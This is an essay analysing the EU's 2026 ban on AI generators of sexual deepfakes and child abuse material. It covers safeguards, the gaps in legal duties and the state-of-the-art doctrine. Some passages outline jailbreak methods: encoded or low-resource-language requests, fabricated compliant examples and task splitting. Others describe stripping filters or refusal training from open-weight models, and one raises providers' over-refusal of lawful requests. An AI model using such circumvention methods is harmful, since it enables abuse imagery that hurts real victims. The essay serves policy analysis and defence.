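# Can a legal duty to prevent harmful AI outputs keep up with the technology?

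## Harmful outputs, safeguards and kinds of legal duty

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Developers train them on very large collections of examples, often gathered from the internet. The models learn statistical patterns from these examples, such as how the words of a caption relate to the look of a picture, and can then produce pictures for new captions. Most of what people make this way is lawful, but the law forbids some of it, including sexual images of real people made without their consent and sexual images of children.

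Legislators used to deal with harmful material mainly by punishing the person who made or shared it. They have begun to place a duty on the provider as well, meaning the company or person that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Here, a harmful output is any text, image, audio or video from an AI system that the law forbids or that a duty tells the provider to prevent. Providers can make such outputs rare, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, they still cannot fully prevent general-purpose systems from carrying out even well-known and overtly harmful requests.

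### How a model comes to produce unlawful material

The simplest route runs through the training data. Developers often scrape pictures from the internet with little cleaning, and investigators have found child abuse images in datasets behind popular models, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount. (The team comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a child-protection organisation.)

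A model can also produce something absent from its training data by combining things that appeared there separately, which researchers call concept fusion. Kale and colleagues could not lawfully generate abuse images to study this effect, so they instead trained image models on photographs of blonde people and photographs of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. Given enough training pictures, the models produced blonde people in glasses. By the same mechanism, a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images without having been trained on any. Many systems also edit pictures that users upload, so an offender can start from an ordinary photograph of a real person.

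The last route opens after release, when anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Offenders train such models further on abuse material, using their own computers and software that requires little skill. The makers of "nudifying" apps build on the same models. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open-weight models, so the original provider is usually not involved when the harm occurs.

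### Where a provider can act

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from producing a harmful output. Lawyers and engineers list much the same safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation, part of the preamble that explains the ban, lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters, abuse detection and procedures for acting on reports, among others. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report on weapons and cyberattacks by the research institute GovAI, also covers data filtering, later training and monitoring, and adds tests before release and limits on who gets access.

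The earliest place to act is the training data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes the company's practice of detecting and removing abuse material in its training data and reporting what it confirms. Providers generally detect such material by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known images and by running classifiers, programs that sort content into categories. Removing it has limited effect because models can combine concepts they learned separately (concept fusion), so child-safety organisations also recommend taking children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested that advice. They compared more than twenty automatic methods of spotting children in images and captions, then trained models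 from scratch on filtered datasets, using glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Even after the filter had removed 94 per cent of the pictures of children, the models could still generate children in glasses. These children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, but this helps a rule that protects everyone under 18 only in some cases, since a child who looks six years older may still look under 18.

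After this first round of training, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests. People rate its answers, and the training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they rated highly. Staff also try to provoke harmful answers and train the model on the failures they find. They need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so refusals are weakest for the kinds of requests nobody has tested. For instance, chatbots give harmful answers more often in languages that are scarce in their training data.

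Filters are separate programs around the model. One checks the request before the model receives it, and another checks the output before the user sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though they need extra computing power and are somewhat vulnerable to attack. But they depend on the provider running the system. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can switch off its filter, and can often undo the model's refusal training with a little more training.

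Account monitoring has the same precondition. OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent it 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content. These figures count some users and pictures more than once and include uploads as well as requests, so they show how much the company detected but not how often its safeguards failed.

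The remaining option is to correct failures after someone reports them. The provider can block the method that got past the safeguards, add it to the next round of refusal training or close the account. If abuse material turns up in the training data after release, the thorough fix is to retrain the model without it, which can be prohibitively expensive. Cheaper techniques suppress a concept inside a finished model, but they can't guarantee that it is gone, and a well-chosen prompt can bring it back.

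American law forbids anyone to generate child abuse material on purpose, even to test a safeguard. Developers therefore test with stand-in concepts or skip testing, and a provider may not know how well its safeguards against such material work.

### Accidents and opponents

Because every layer of safeguards misses some harmful requests, providers use several layers, a practice known as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice matters less if the next slice is solid at that spot. Suppose, for example, that three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, independently of one another. Only one harmful request in a thousand would then get through all three.

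That is a good result for accidents, because someone who makes a harmful request through clumsy wording tries only once or twice. But an opponent keeps trying. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, the probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and a script can make all of them automatically. Even this understates the risk, because a real opponent does not try at random. Each refusal gives them a hint about what to change, and they look for one phrasing that gets past all three layers, so the layers' failures are no longer independent. Whoever finds that phrasing can post it online, and the next person needs only one attempt.

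A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce an output its safeguards should have blocked. Crude jailbreaks include writing a forbidden request in Morse code or Swahili, placing invented examples of a compliant chatbot before the real question, and splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Most of these tricks fail on many current models, but attackers keep finding new ones, and one initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of "cat and mouse", in which developers patch the attacks they have seen and attackers move on to others. Measured success rates have fallen but were still relatively high in early 2026. Kale and colleagues note that, with child abuse material, offenders collaborate to get round safeguards.

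Testing a safeguard shows how it performs against the attacks that the testers knew or could invent at the time. Even a sound result can go out of date without any change to the model. Crash tests of a guard rail, by contrast, stay valid for years, because drivers do not search the rail for weak points. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, a voluntary document that sets out ways to comply with the AI Act, reflects this concern. It says safeguards must be robust enough "under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaks and hostile retraining as examples.

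### Two ways to owe something

Lawyers, especially in continental Europe, distinguish obligations of result from obligations of means. A person breaks an obligation of result whenever the promised outcome does not occur or the forbidden one does. A courier who accepts a parcel, for example, must deliver it, and having driven carefully does not excuse a failure to deliver. An obligation of means requires adequate measures, so a person can meet it even if the outcome is bad. A doctor who treats pneumonia must provide competent treatment but need not cure the patient. In common-law countries, the duty of "best efforts" is a close equivalent of the obligation of means, as explained in a commentary on contract principles by OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law in the Caribbean.

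The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, contain both kinds of duty. One article, reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, requires someone who owes best efforts to do what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do. The next article, also on Unilex, lists factors for deciding which duty a contract creates: its wording, its price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The last two factors explain why a doctor, unlike a courier, owes only best efforts, since parcels nearly always arrive but patients sometimes die under excellent care or do not take their pills.

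On both counts, the provider of a generative model looks more like the doctor. Failure is a normal risk, and users influence the outcome, some of them by trying to produce what the duty forbids. The comparison is imperfect because these rules are for contracts, where the other party has agreed to the terms and can use them to protect itself. The person depicted in a sexual deepfake has made no such agreement. Kale and colleagues argue that child safety demands strong guarantees, since the output is itself illegal in most countries and can harm a particular child. On that view, how hard a provider tried to prevent the output is irrelevant.

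An obligation of result is clear. An authority needs only the image and proof that the system produced it, so nobody has to argue about the quality of a filter. The obligation can also stay the same as the technology changes, because it leaves the choice of method to the provider. But a provider of a general image model can be certain of meeting it only by withdrawing the model, or by cutting its abilities so far that lawful uses are lost too. The law often demands results that nobody achieves every time, and this works where the consequence is compensation, which a company can build into its prices. Couriers, for example, lose parcels, pay for them and stay in business. The approach works much less well for a ban. If a single output were enough for a breach, practically every provider of a capable image model would be in breach within weeks of release, and the authority would in effect be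 choosing whom to pursue.

Providers can meet an obligation of means, but it is hard to know when they have done so. "Reasonable" measures could mean two layers of safeguards or six, and tests against last year's jailbreaks or against a hired team of attackers. A careful company may spend heavily and still lose in court, while a careless one claims that its measures were reasonable. This uncertainty also burdens small firms more than large ones. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) notes that unclear rules and compliance costs under the EU's data protection law fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized companies.

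### The pacing problem

Vague wording would do less damage if legislators could clarify it quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with some of its rules due to apply only years later. The amendment that contains the ban moved faster. The Commission published its proposal for the amending package on 19 November 2025, according to *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Parliament and Council adopted the package, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Its new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A change that legislators treated as urgent therefore took 54 weeks from proposal to application.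 A provider can replace its model several times in that period, and an attacker can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

Scholars of law and technology call this mismatch the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Technological development is accelerating, while legislatures, agencies and courts are not speeding up and some may be slowing down. As a result, some problems are covered only by obsolete rules or by no rules at all.

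Legislators have several devices for writing a duty that can outlast the technology of its day:

- Open wording states an aim and leaves the measure to the provider, as where the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, an example that Pouget and Zuhdi use.
- A state-of-the-art clause ties the required measures to current technical practice or knowledge, so that the duty can rise without a new vote.
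- A standard moves the detail into a technical document that specialists write and can revise, and a company that follows it may gain a legal presumption that it complies.
- A numerical limit gives everyone the same figure to check, but it can go stale, and the chairs who drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter* warned in 2025 that the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, might cover hundreds of models within a few years.
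- A duty to update obliges the provider to keep revising its own work, as in that same chapter, under which signatories generally send the EU's AI Office a fresh risk report on their most capable models at least every six months.

The EU's ban on sexual deepfake generators uses open wording, refers to the state of the art, and imposes a duty to correct misuse that comes to light.

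## How the EU ban on sexual deepfake generators is worded

At the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated countless sexual deepfakes of people who had not agreed to them, including children. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that this probably drew more public attention than any earlier case. Previous scandals had mostly involved "nudifiers", small websites and apps that turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude and are simple enough for children to use. A law against tools built for undressing people would not have covered Grok, which is a general-purpose chatbot. A ban that covers both has to define the duties of companies that make ordinary image generators.

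Members of the European Parliament first pushed for such a ban. They attached it to the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission designed to simplify the AI Act, which also postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Council, where national governments sit, added a prohibition to its own negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal*, which cites the news site The Record. The law firm Arthur Cox dates the political deal on the package to 7 May. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57. A breach carries the AI Act's heaviest penalty, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

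### What material the ban covers

EU legislators added two prohibitions to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the generation or manipulation itself, so posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to a deepfake.

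Much of the detail is in recital 12, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out in full. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. Under recital 12, realism depends on the person's face, voice or body and not on the setting, so the ban would cover a lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon but not a cartoon. The ban also excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. It therefore does not cover an edit that puts a stranger in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating the result. A new paragraph 1b also excludes retouching. Someone who brightens an existing nude photograph or changes its background has not "manipulated" it, provided that the edit exposes no more of the body and does not change the sexual activity.

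Point (bb) deals with child sexual abuse material and uses the definition in a 2011 directive. It covers wholly synthetic pictures and requires no identifiable victim. The only exception is for conduct that national law does not treat as "without right". Recital 13 gives the examples of police work and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see whether its safeguards hold. The exception matters because a provider can hardly show that its safeguards work if testing them is a crime. But it depends on the law of each member state, and *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, the international association of abuse-reporting hotlines, describes it as limited. The exception also does not protect safety teams in the United States, where such tests remain illegal.

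Users have a narrower duty than providers. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental outputs do not count. Someone who jailbreaks a well-protected model for that purpose breaks the ban. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital-rights blog, reads the ban as covering private individuals at their home computers. That reading is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Alexandersson also notes that national criminal law will usually deal with such cases.

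### When a provider breaks the ban

Paragraph 1a narrows both prohibitions for providers. A provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service if producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. For every other system, a breach requires all of the following:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
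- A user can reach that outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" the outcome and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

So the provider of a general image model does not breach the article just because the model produces one forbidden picture. Although the article is worded as a prohibition, for these systems it works largely as an obligation of means, which is a duty to make reasonable efforts rather than to guarantee a result. The provider can defend itself on any of the three points, and each leaves some questions unresolved.

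#### Intended purpose

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a website that offers a menu of sex acts to apply to an uploaded photograph can hardly deny its purpose. The provider can argue that the site is only for pictures of people who have consented, since point (ba) does not forbid consensual material. Under Recital 12, however, such a system should have means for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person in the picture.

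Existing sites fall far short of this. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites appeared to rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have obtained consent. A ticked box shows only that the person uploading the photograph claimed to have consent, and the person shown in it may never have heard of the site.

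It is harder to prove what these sites' safeguards stop. Mantzarlis did not want to use a real person's photograph without consent and so tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated one. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence that the sites do little to screen pictures. But a synthetic photograph does not show an identifiable person, so the nudes were not themselves forbidden, and a site could claim that its checks would have caught a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legally protected way to test the sites with photographs that real people have donated.

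#### A "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"

A provider that relies on this element must show that nobody could reasonably have predicted the output, or that it was a fluke. After Grok, the maker of a capable image editor will struggle to argue that it did not expect users to try undressing people. It also cannot safely rely on having kept abuse images out of its training data, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. The article covers this case because it refers to a system's capabilities as well as its training.

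The meaning of "reproducible" is less certain. It could mean that the same prompt works again, that other people can repeat the method, or that the output appears at some minimum rate, and these readings can lead to different results. Suppose one kind of prompt yields a forbidden picture once in 10,000 attempts. An inspector who tries it a hundred times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no forbidden picture and may conclude that the outcome is not reproducible. But a service that receives a million such prompts will produce about a hundred of these pictures.

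#### "Without requiring significant technical modification"

This phrase protects a provider whose system becomes dangerous only after someone else has significantly modified it. The protection does not cover jailbreaks done through prompts alone, since a prompt does not modify the system. Recital 12 confirms this by requiring safeguards to account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant modification.

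The wording is hardest to apply to changes that go further than a prompt but stop short of rebuilding the model. Switching off the output filter of an open-weight model may only require deleting a line of code. A user can also add a LoRA, a small file of extra parameters, that someone else has trained to produce nudes. Both steps are technical modifications, but whether they are significant depends on whether the word refers to the effort and skill involved or to the change in what the system does. Installing a ready-made LoRA takes very little effort, yet it can turn a model that cannot produce convincing nudes into one that can.

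#### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

"Reasonable" and "adequate" set different tests. According to recital 12, safeguards must be reasonable "for the specific AI system", which lets an authority expect more from a photo editor with millions of users than from a tool that draws floor plans. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on current technical practice and on results. The recital lists possible measures but does not specify how many a provider needs. In practice, a provider will want to record which safeguards it chose, why it rejected others, and what its tests found.

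#### "Reliably prevent"

The reliability requirement is the wording in the article that comes closest to an obligation of result. A court could reasonably find that a filter is not reliable if it lets through one prohibited request in fifty. Recital 12 is milder, since it also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. Providers will prefer the recital's version, but the article is binding.

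Under the recital, the reduction has to occur "in each specific case", which is ambiguous. A case could be an AI system, so that an authority can look at overall rates, or a single request, so that a very low overall rate may not help a provider whose filter reliably misses one type of prompt. The first reading fits better with the rest of the recital, which refers to likelihood and to the specific system, but a victim's lawyer could use the phrase to argue for the second.

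#### The duty to correct misuse

A provider must also be able to respond when its safeguards fail. Under Recital 12, this includes cases where someone circumvents them, so a provider that learns of a working jailbreak cannot simply blame the user. If a provider keeps control of its system, for example by running it through a website, its response could include ways to report misuse and follow it up, within the limits of privacy law.

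Neither the article nor the recital sets a deadline. Blocking a published jailbreak within a day is clearly better than waiting three months, but the text doesn't specify when between the two a delay becomes illegal. It is also unclear what counts as a report. A victim's complaint surely does, but a post on an obscure forum where users swap prompts may not, unless someone alerts the provider to it.

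The wording also creates a timing problem. It prohibits a provider from placing such a system on the market or putting it into service, and Article 3 of the AI Act defines placing on the market as making a system available for the first time. Misuse happens later. If a system had good safeguards at launch but the provider then ignored repeated reports of misuse, an authority could argue that the system never had a working means of correction. The provider would answer that it had one at launch. A court has good reason to reject that answer, because accepting it would remove most of the duty, but the wording does not rule it out.

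### When the best available safeguards still fail

Recital 12 treats safeguards as adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital joins these two conditions with "and". Safeguards that meet the first condition usually meet the second, because state-of-the-art methods are the most effective available. But if even those methods fail too often, safeguards can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

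Current state-of-the-art safeguards may already fall short of reducing the likelihood of forbidden pictures "sufficiently". Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts that request a picture of someone naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get round these blocks. Suppose a provider has installed every safeguard that its leading competitors use, and testers still obtain forbidden pictures with a few hours' work. The provider has matched the state of the art, but whether it has reduced the likelihood "sufficiently" depends on what the reduction is measured against.

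One possibility is to measure it against what anyone can achieve. The provider then passes, but the second condition adds almost nothing to the first, and if every provider's safeguards were equally weak, all of them would be lawful. Recital 14 gives this reading some support, because it would be hard to call a duty reasonable if nobody could meet it, and the recital defends the ban as proportionate partly on the ground that providers whose systems have another purpose need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

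The alternative is to measure it against the harm. Some rate of forbidden outputs would then be too high however competing systems perform, and a provider that could not get below it would have to keep its system off the market. People expect product law to be as strict about a toy that no manufacturer can make safe. This reading also fits the words "reliably prevent" better. But nobody has set the rate, and it is unclear whether it should measure the share of forbidden pictures that get through or their total number. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 forbidden pictures has cut the likelihood by 99 per cent, whether it lets through one picture a month or ten thousand.

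The conflict is narrower than it first appears because providers can do more than improve their filters. The recital's list includes usage restrictions. A provider whose image editor keeps undressing people could stop accepting uploaded photographs of people, or refuse all realistic nudity. Either step would be crude and would restrict lawful users, but it would work much better than more refusal training. A provider that says the best safeguards fail will often mean the best safeguards that leave its product's attractive features intact. An authority can then ask whether keeping those features was reasonable. For a hosted system, the most workable way to read the two conditions together seems to be that the provider must at least match the state of the art, and must also give up some capability if the failure rate stays high.

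The opposite case, in which a provider uses an unusual method that works, causes less trouble. Recital 12 provides that safeguards are adequate if they meet both conditions, but not that they must meet both to be adequate. A small company that trained its model without any pictures of people could therefore argue that it needs none of the filters its larger rivals run.

The European Commission may settle some of these questions. On 2 December 2026 it published draft guidelines on how the two prohibitions apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) describes the draft as an addition to the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Providers therefore have to comply with the ban for at least its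 first five weeks while the official explanation of its wording can still change.

Even the final version of the guidelines will have limited authority. The European Commission describes its existing guidelines as non-binding and says that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. If the guidelines set a clear test, such as a set number of attempts by skilled attackers, national authorities would probably follow it, and a provider that passed would have a good argument that it had complied. But a court could still find that passing was not enough. There is no harmonised standard to rely on either, because the first batch that the Commission requested covers high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains.

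### Open-source releases

Once a provider has published its model's parameters, it cannot remove a capability from copies it no longer controls. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but Alexandersson points out that the exemption does not cover the practices banned in Article 5.

Recital 12 mentions open-source releases once, in its passage on correcting misuse. Corrective measures must be reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy". A provider that learns of a jailbreak in a downloadable model might therefore have to publish a repaired version and take down the old files. It would not be in breach merely because old copies still circulate.

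The recital makes no such express allowance for prevention. A provider that knows it cannot correct its mistakes after an open release has more reason to prevent them beforehand, just as a company that cannot recall a product should test it more thoroughly. One could also infer that the provider should get the same leniency throughout, since safeguards need only be reasonable for the specific system, but the case for strictness is at least as strong. On the stricter reading, the provider has to rely on safeguards inside the model, chiefly the choice of training data, because a filter that users can delete in a minute does not "reliably prevent" harmful outputs. The experiments with children in glasses suggest this would be difficult, since models could still combine the two concepts after their training data was heavily filtered.

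The ban may not apply to published parameters at all, because it covers AI *systems*. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Alexandersson says it is unclear whether the ban covers distributing a model's parameters in the same way as offering a finished tool, but writes without qualification in the same post that anyone who trains a LoRA for undressing people and shares it in the EU is breaking the law. That result would be sensible, but a court would have to treat the LoRA, an add-on file, as a system or an essential part of one. Recital 12 shows only that legislators expected some AI systems to be released to the public as open source.

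Mantzarlis found at least two nudifier sites sending photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites are plainly providers of a system with a forbidden purpose. Alibaba's legal position would depend on whether the model it released counts as a system, whether the sites had to modify it significantly, and what safeguards it had at release.

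### Objections from both sides

In April 2026, while the EU institutions were still negotiating, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers of open-source models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver's summary of the argument, such liability would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. A university group that publishes a model for others to study can't keep it on its own servers or pay for a monitoring team, as a large company can.

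Köver replies that the final rules take this into account, because anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. Neither Article 5 nor recital 12 contains such a rule. Article 25 of the AI Act does have one, under which the original provider ceases to be the provider after certain changes, but it concerns high-risk systems. Under the ban, the phrase about significant technical modification and the general limit of reasonableness protect open-source developers from being liable for *every* misuse. They give much less protection to a developer whose model can generate sexual deepfakes once someone deletes a filter, and that developer cannot know in advance whether it is liable.

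Other critics want the ban to reach further. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women members, though this figure includes search results that lead to no picture. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. A finding more relevant to the ban's wording is that 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudifier next to a named person's portrait or biography.

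Shultz and colleagues recommend that the rules also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A gateway site picks the victim and directs the user to the tool, but it generates nothing, so it does not obviously place an AI system on the market. The case for covering open-weight models is stronger for child abuse material, because most of it comes from models that offenders have downloaded and altered. The phrase about significant modification reassures open-source developers, but it also frees the original provider from responsibility for much of this harm. Legislators could not fully satisfy both AlgorithmWatch and Shultz and colleagues, and the balance between them now depends on how "significant" is interpreted.

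Alexandersson raises a different worry, that providers will block too much, which engineers call over-refusal. An image generator cannot determine whether the person in an uploaded photograph has consented. The provider risks a fine of up to 7 per cent of its turnover if the generator wrongly allows a picture, but only an annoyed customer if it wrongly refuses one. A cautious company will therefore refuse any borderline request, including medical illustrations, swimwear advertising and nudes that an artist's model has agreed to.

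Legislators answer in recital 14 that the ban is "closely tailored" because it concerns realistic depictions of identifiable people and leaves consensual material alone. Recital 12 also protects medical simulations and applications for trying on clothes. These limits restrict what an authority may punish but do not oblige a company to provide anything, so the incentive that Alexandersson describes remains. This matters little when a filter refuses to undress a photograph of a real person, since lawful users lose little and victims are spared a great deal. It matters more when the filter also rejects breast-cancer diagrams or classical paintings, and a provider that wanted to show its safeguards were "reasonable" would do well to measure those refusals too.

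Alexandersson also doubts that developers around the world will respect the ban, and expects some users to move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. The nudifier sites that were still online on 2 December received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, according to Mantzarlis's figures for the ten largest. Their being online on the first day is weak evidence about how well the law works, because authorities had not yet had time to enforce it. But it does show that the wording about adequate safeguards will have least effect on sites like these, whose purpose is already forbidden and whose operators still have to be found. The Commission has started with the companies that lead users to such tools. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to demand information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google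 Search and Meta about what they do to keep nudification apps from spreading.

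## What "state of the art" means in law

Recital 12 of the EU ban compares a provider's safeguards with "state-of-the-art measures", but neither the recital nor the rest of the AI Act defines the term. This is normal in EU law. Schmitz found the phrase in laws on data protection, network security, medical devices, radio equipment and machinery, none of which contains a standard definition of it (*Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*). Legislators deliberately leave the term open so that the duty can become stricter as the technology improves.

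The clause works much like a rental contract that ties the rent to an inflation index, so the rent can change without anyone rewriting the contract. But nobody publishes an official state of the art in AI safeguards the way a statistical office publishes an inflation index. When a dispute arises, an authority or court has to work it out from research papers, competitors' products and expert testimony.

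The law also has to set the date at which the state of the art is judged. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must consider the state of the art both when it plans its data processing and during the processing itself. Measures that were adequate at launch can therefore become inadequate later. The EU's 2016 directive on network security gives no date, but Schmitz infers from its purpose that operators must keep adapting their measures.

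### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

In 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type of nuclear reactor that produces plutonium, at Kalkar. The owner of a nearby farm sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional appeals court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to Germany's highest court for constitutional matters. On 8 August 1978, in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges upheld the wording. They distinguished three reference points that a statute can use:

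- **Generally recognised rules of technology** are what most practitioners accept. An authority only has to find out the majority view, but that view lags behind new developments.
- **The state of the art** does not depend on general recognition or on confirmation in practice. It is closer to the front of technical development, but the facts are harder for an authority to establish.
- **The state of science and technology**, the reference point in the Atomic Energy Act, also includes the latest scientific knowledge.

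A technique can move from one level to another without changing. Schmitz describes a life cycle in which a measure starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and turns into a generally recognised rule as more people adopt it. Once experts lose confidence in it, nobody should use it. Among AI safeguards, comparing files with fingerprints of known abuse images is probably common enough to be a generally recognised rule. A new commercial classifier for sexual deepfakes could be state of the art before most providers have bought it. Methods for suppressing a concept inside a finished model are still largely at the research stage.

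The boundaries between the three levels are blurred, and a court may have to resolve disputes between engineers. A legal opinion published by GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, even expresses doubt that the levels make much difference in practice. They do at least show that "state of the art" requires more than common practice.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that open wording lets parliament avoid a hard technical question and leaves agencies and courts to answer it. But the judges thought rigid rules would be worse for safety, because they would hold back better protection as well as technical development. They called the open clause a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and considered the executive better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. Parliament keeps some responsibility, since unforeseen developments may oblige it to reconsider its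 original decision.

### Why feasibility does not limit the strictest level

An operator that must meet the state of the art can usually comply by using the best technique available, but that may not be enough under the Atomic Energy Act. According to a passage of the Kalkar decision that GRS quotes, the operator must take the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary, and the authority must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build them.

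A state-of-the-art standard requires only what engineers can already do. The state of science and technology is a stricter standard because it requires whatever scientists think is needed to prevent damage, and they may know that a protection is necessary long before anyone can make it. Suppose researchers showed that no existing safeguard could reliably stop an image model from undressing people. Under a rule like the one for reactors, the provider would have to keep the model off the market until someone invented a safeguard that could.

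German courts also expect more thorough research from an authority at this level. According to GRS, the authority may not simply follow the prevailing opinion among scientists. It must consider every scientifically defensible finding and adopt the safer assumption when in doubt, though it need not follow every isolated view. An authority that treated AI this way could not ignore one team's working jailbreak just because most companies believed their filters were sound.

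Even this level does not require absolute safety. The Federal Constitutional Court held that an authority may license a reactor even though nobody can rule out future damage with complete certainty. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it must be. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a leaflet from a pro-nuclear association, quotes the court's reasoning that demanding absolute safety would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any state approval of technology. The court considered uncertainties beyond the threshold of "practical reason" unavoidable, so all citizens have to bear them.

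AI providers can rely on this only to a limited extent. The court was considering accidents that people can disregard for practical purposes, but users regularly get past the safeguards of image generators. The burden is also less evenly shared, since most of the politicians whom Shultz and colleagues linked to sexual deepfakes and similar material were women.

### Custom and cost in American negligence law

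American courts faced the problem of lagging industries earlier, in cases about negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In the best-known opinion, *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide who should pay for two coal barges that sank in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Other tugs on the same route had received radio weather reports and taken shelter. The two tugs towing the lost barges, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, carried only their crews' private radios, which did not work.

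Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had been as careful as most of its competitors. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, in a passage included in Whitney's teaching extract. Common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Hand wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required." A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it would have brought the warning in time.

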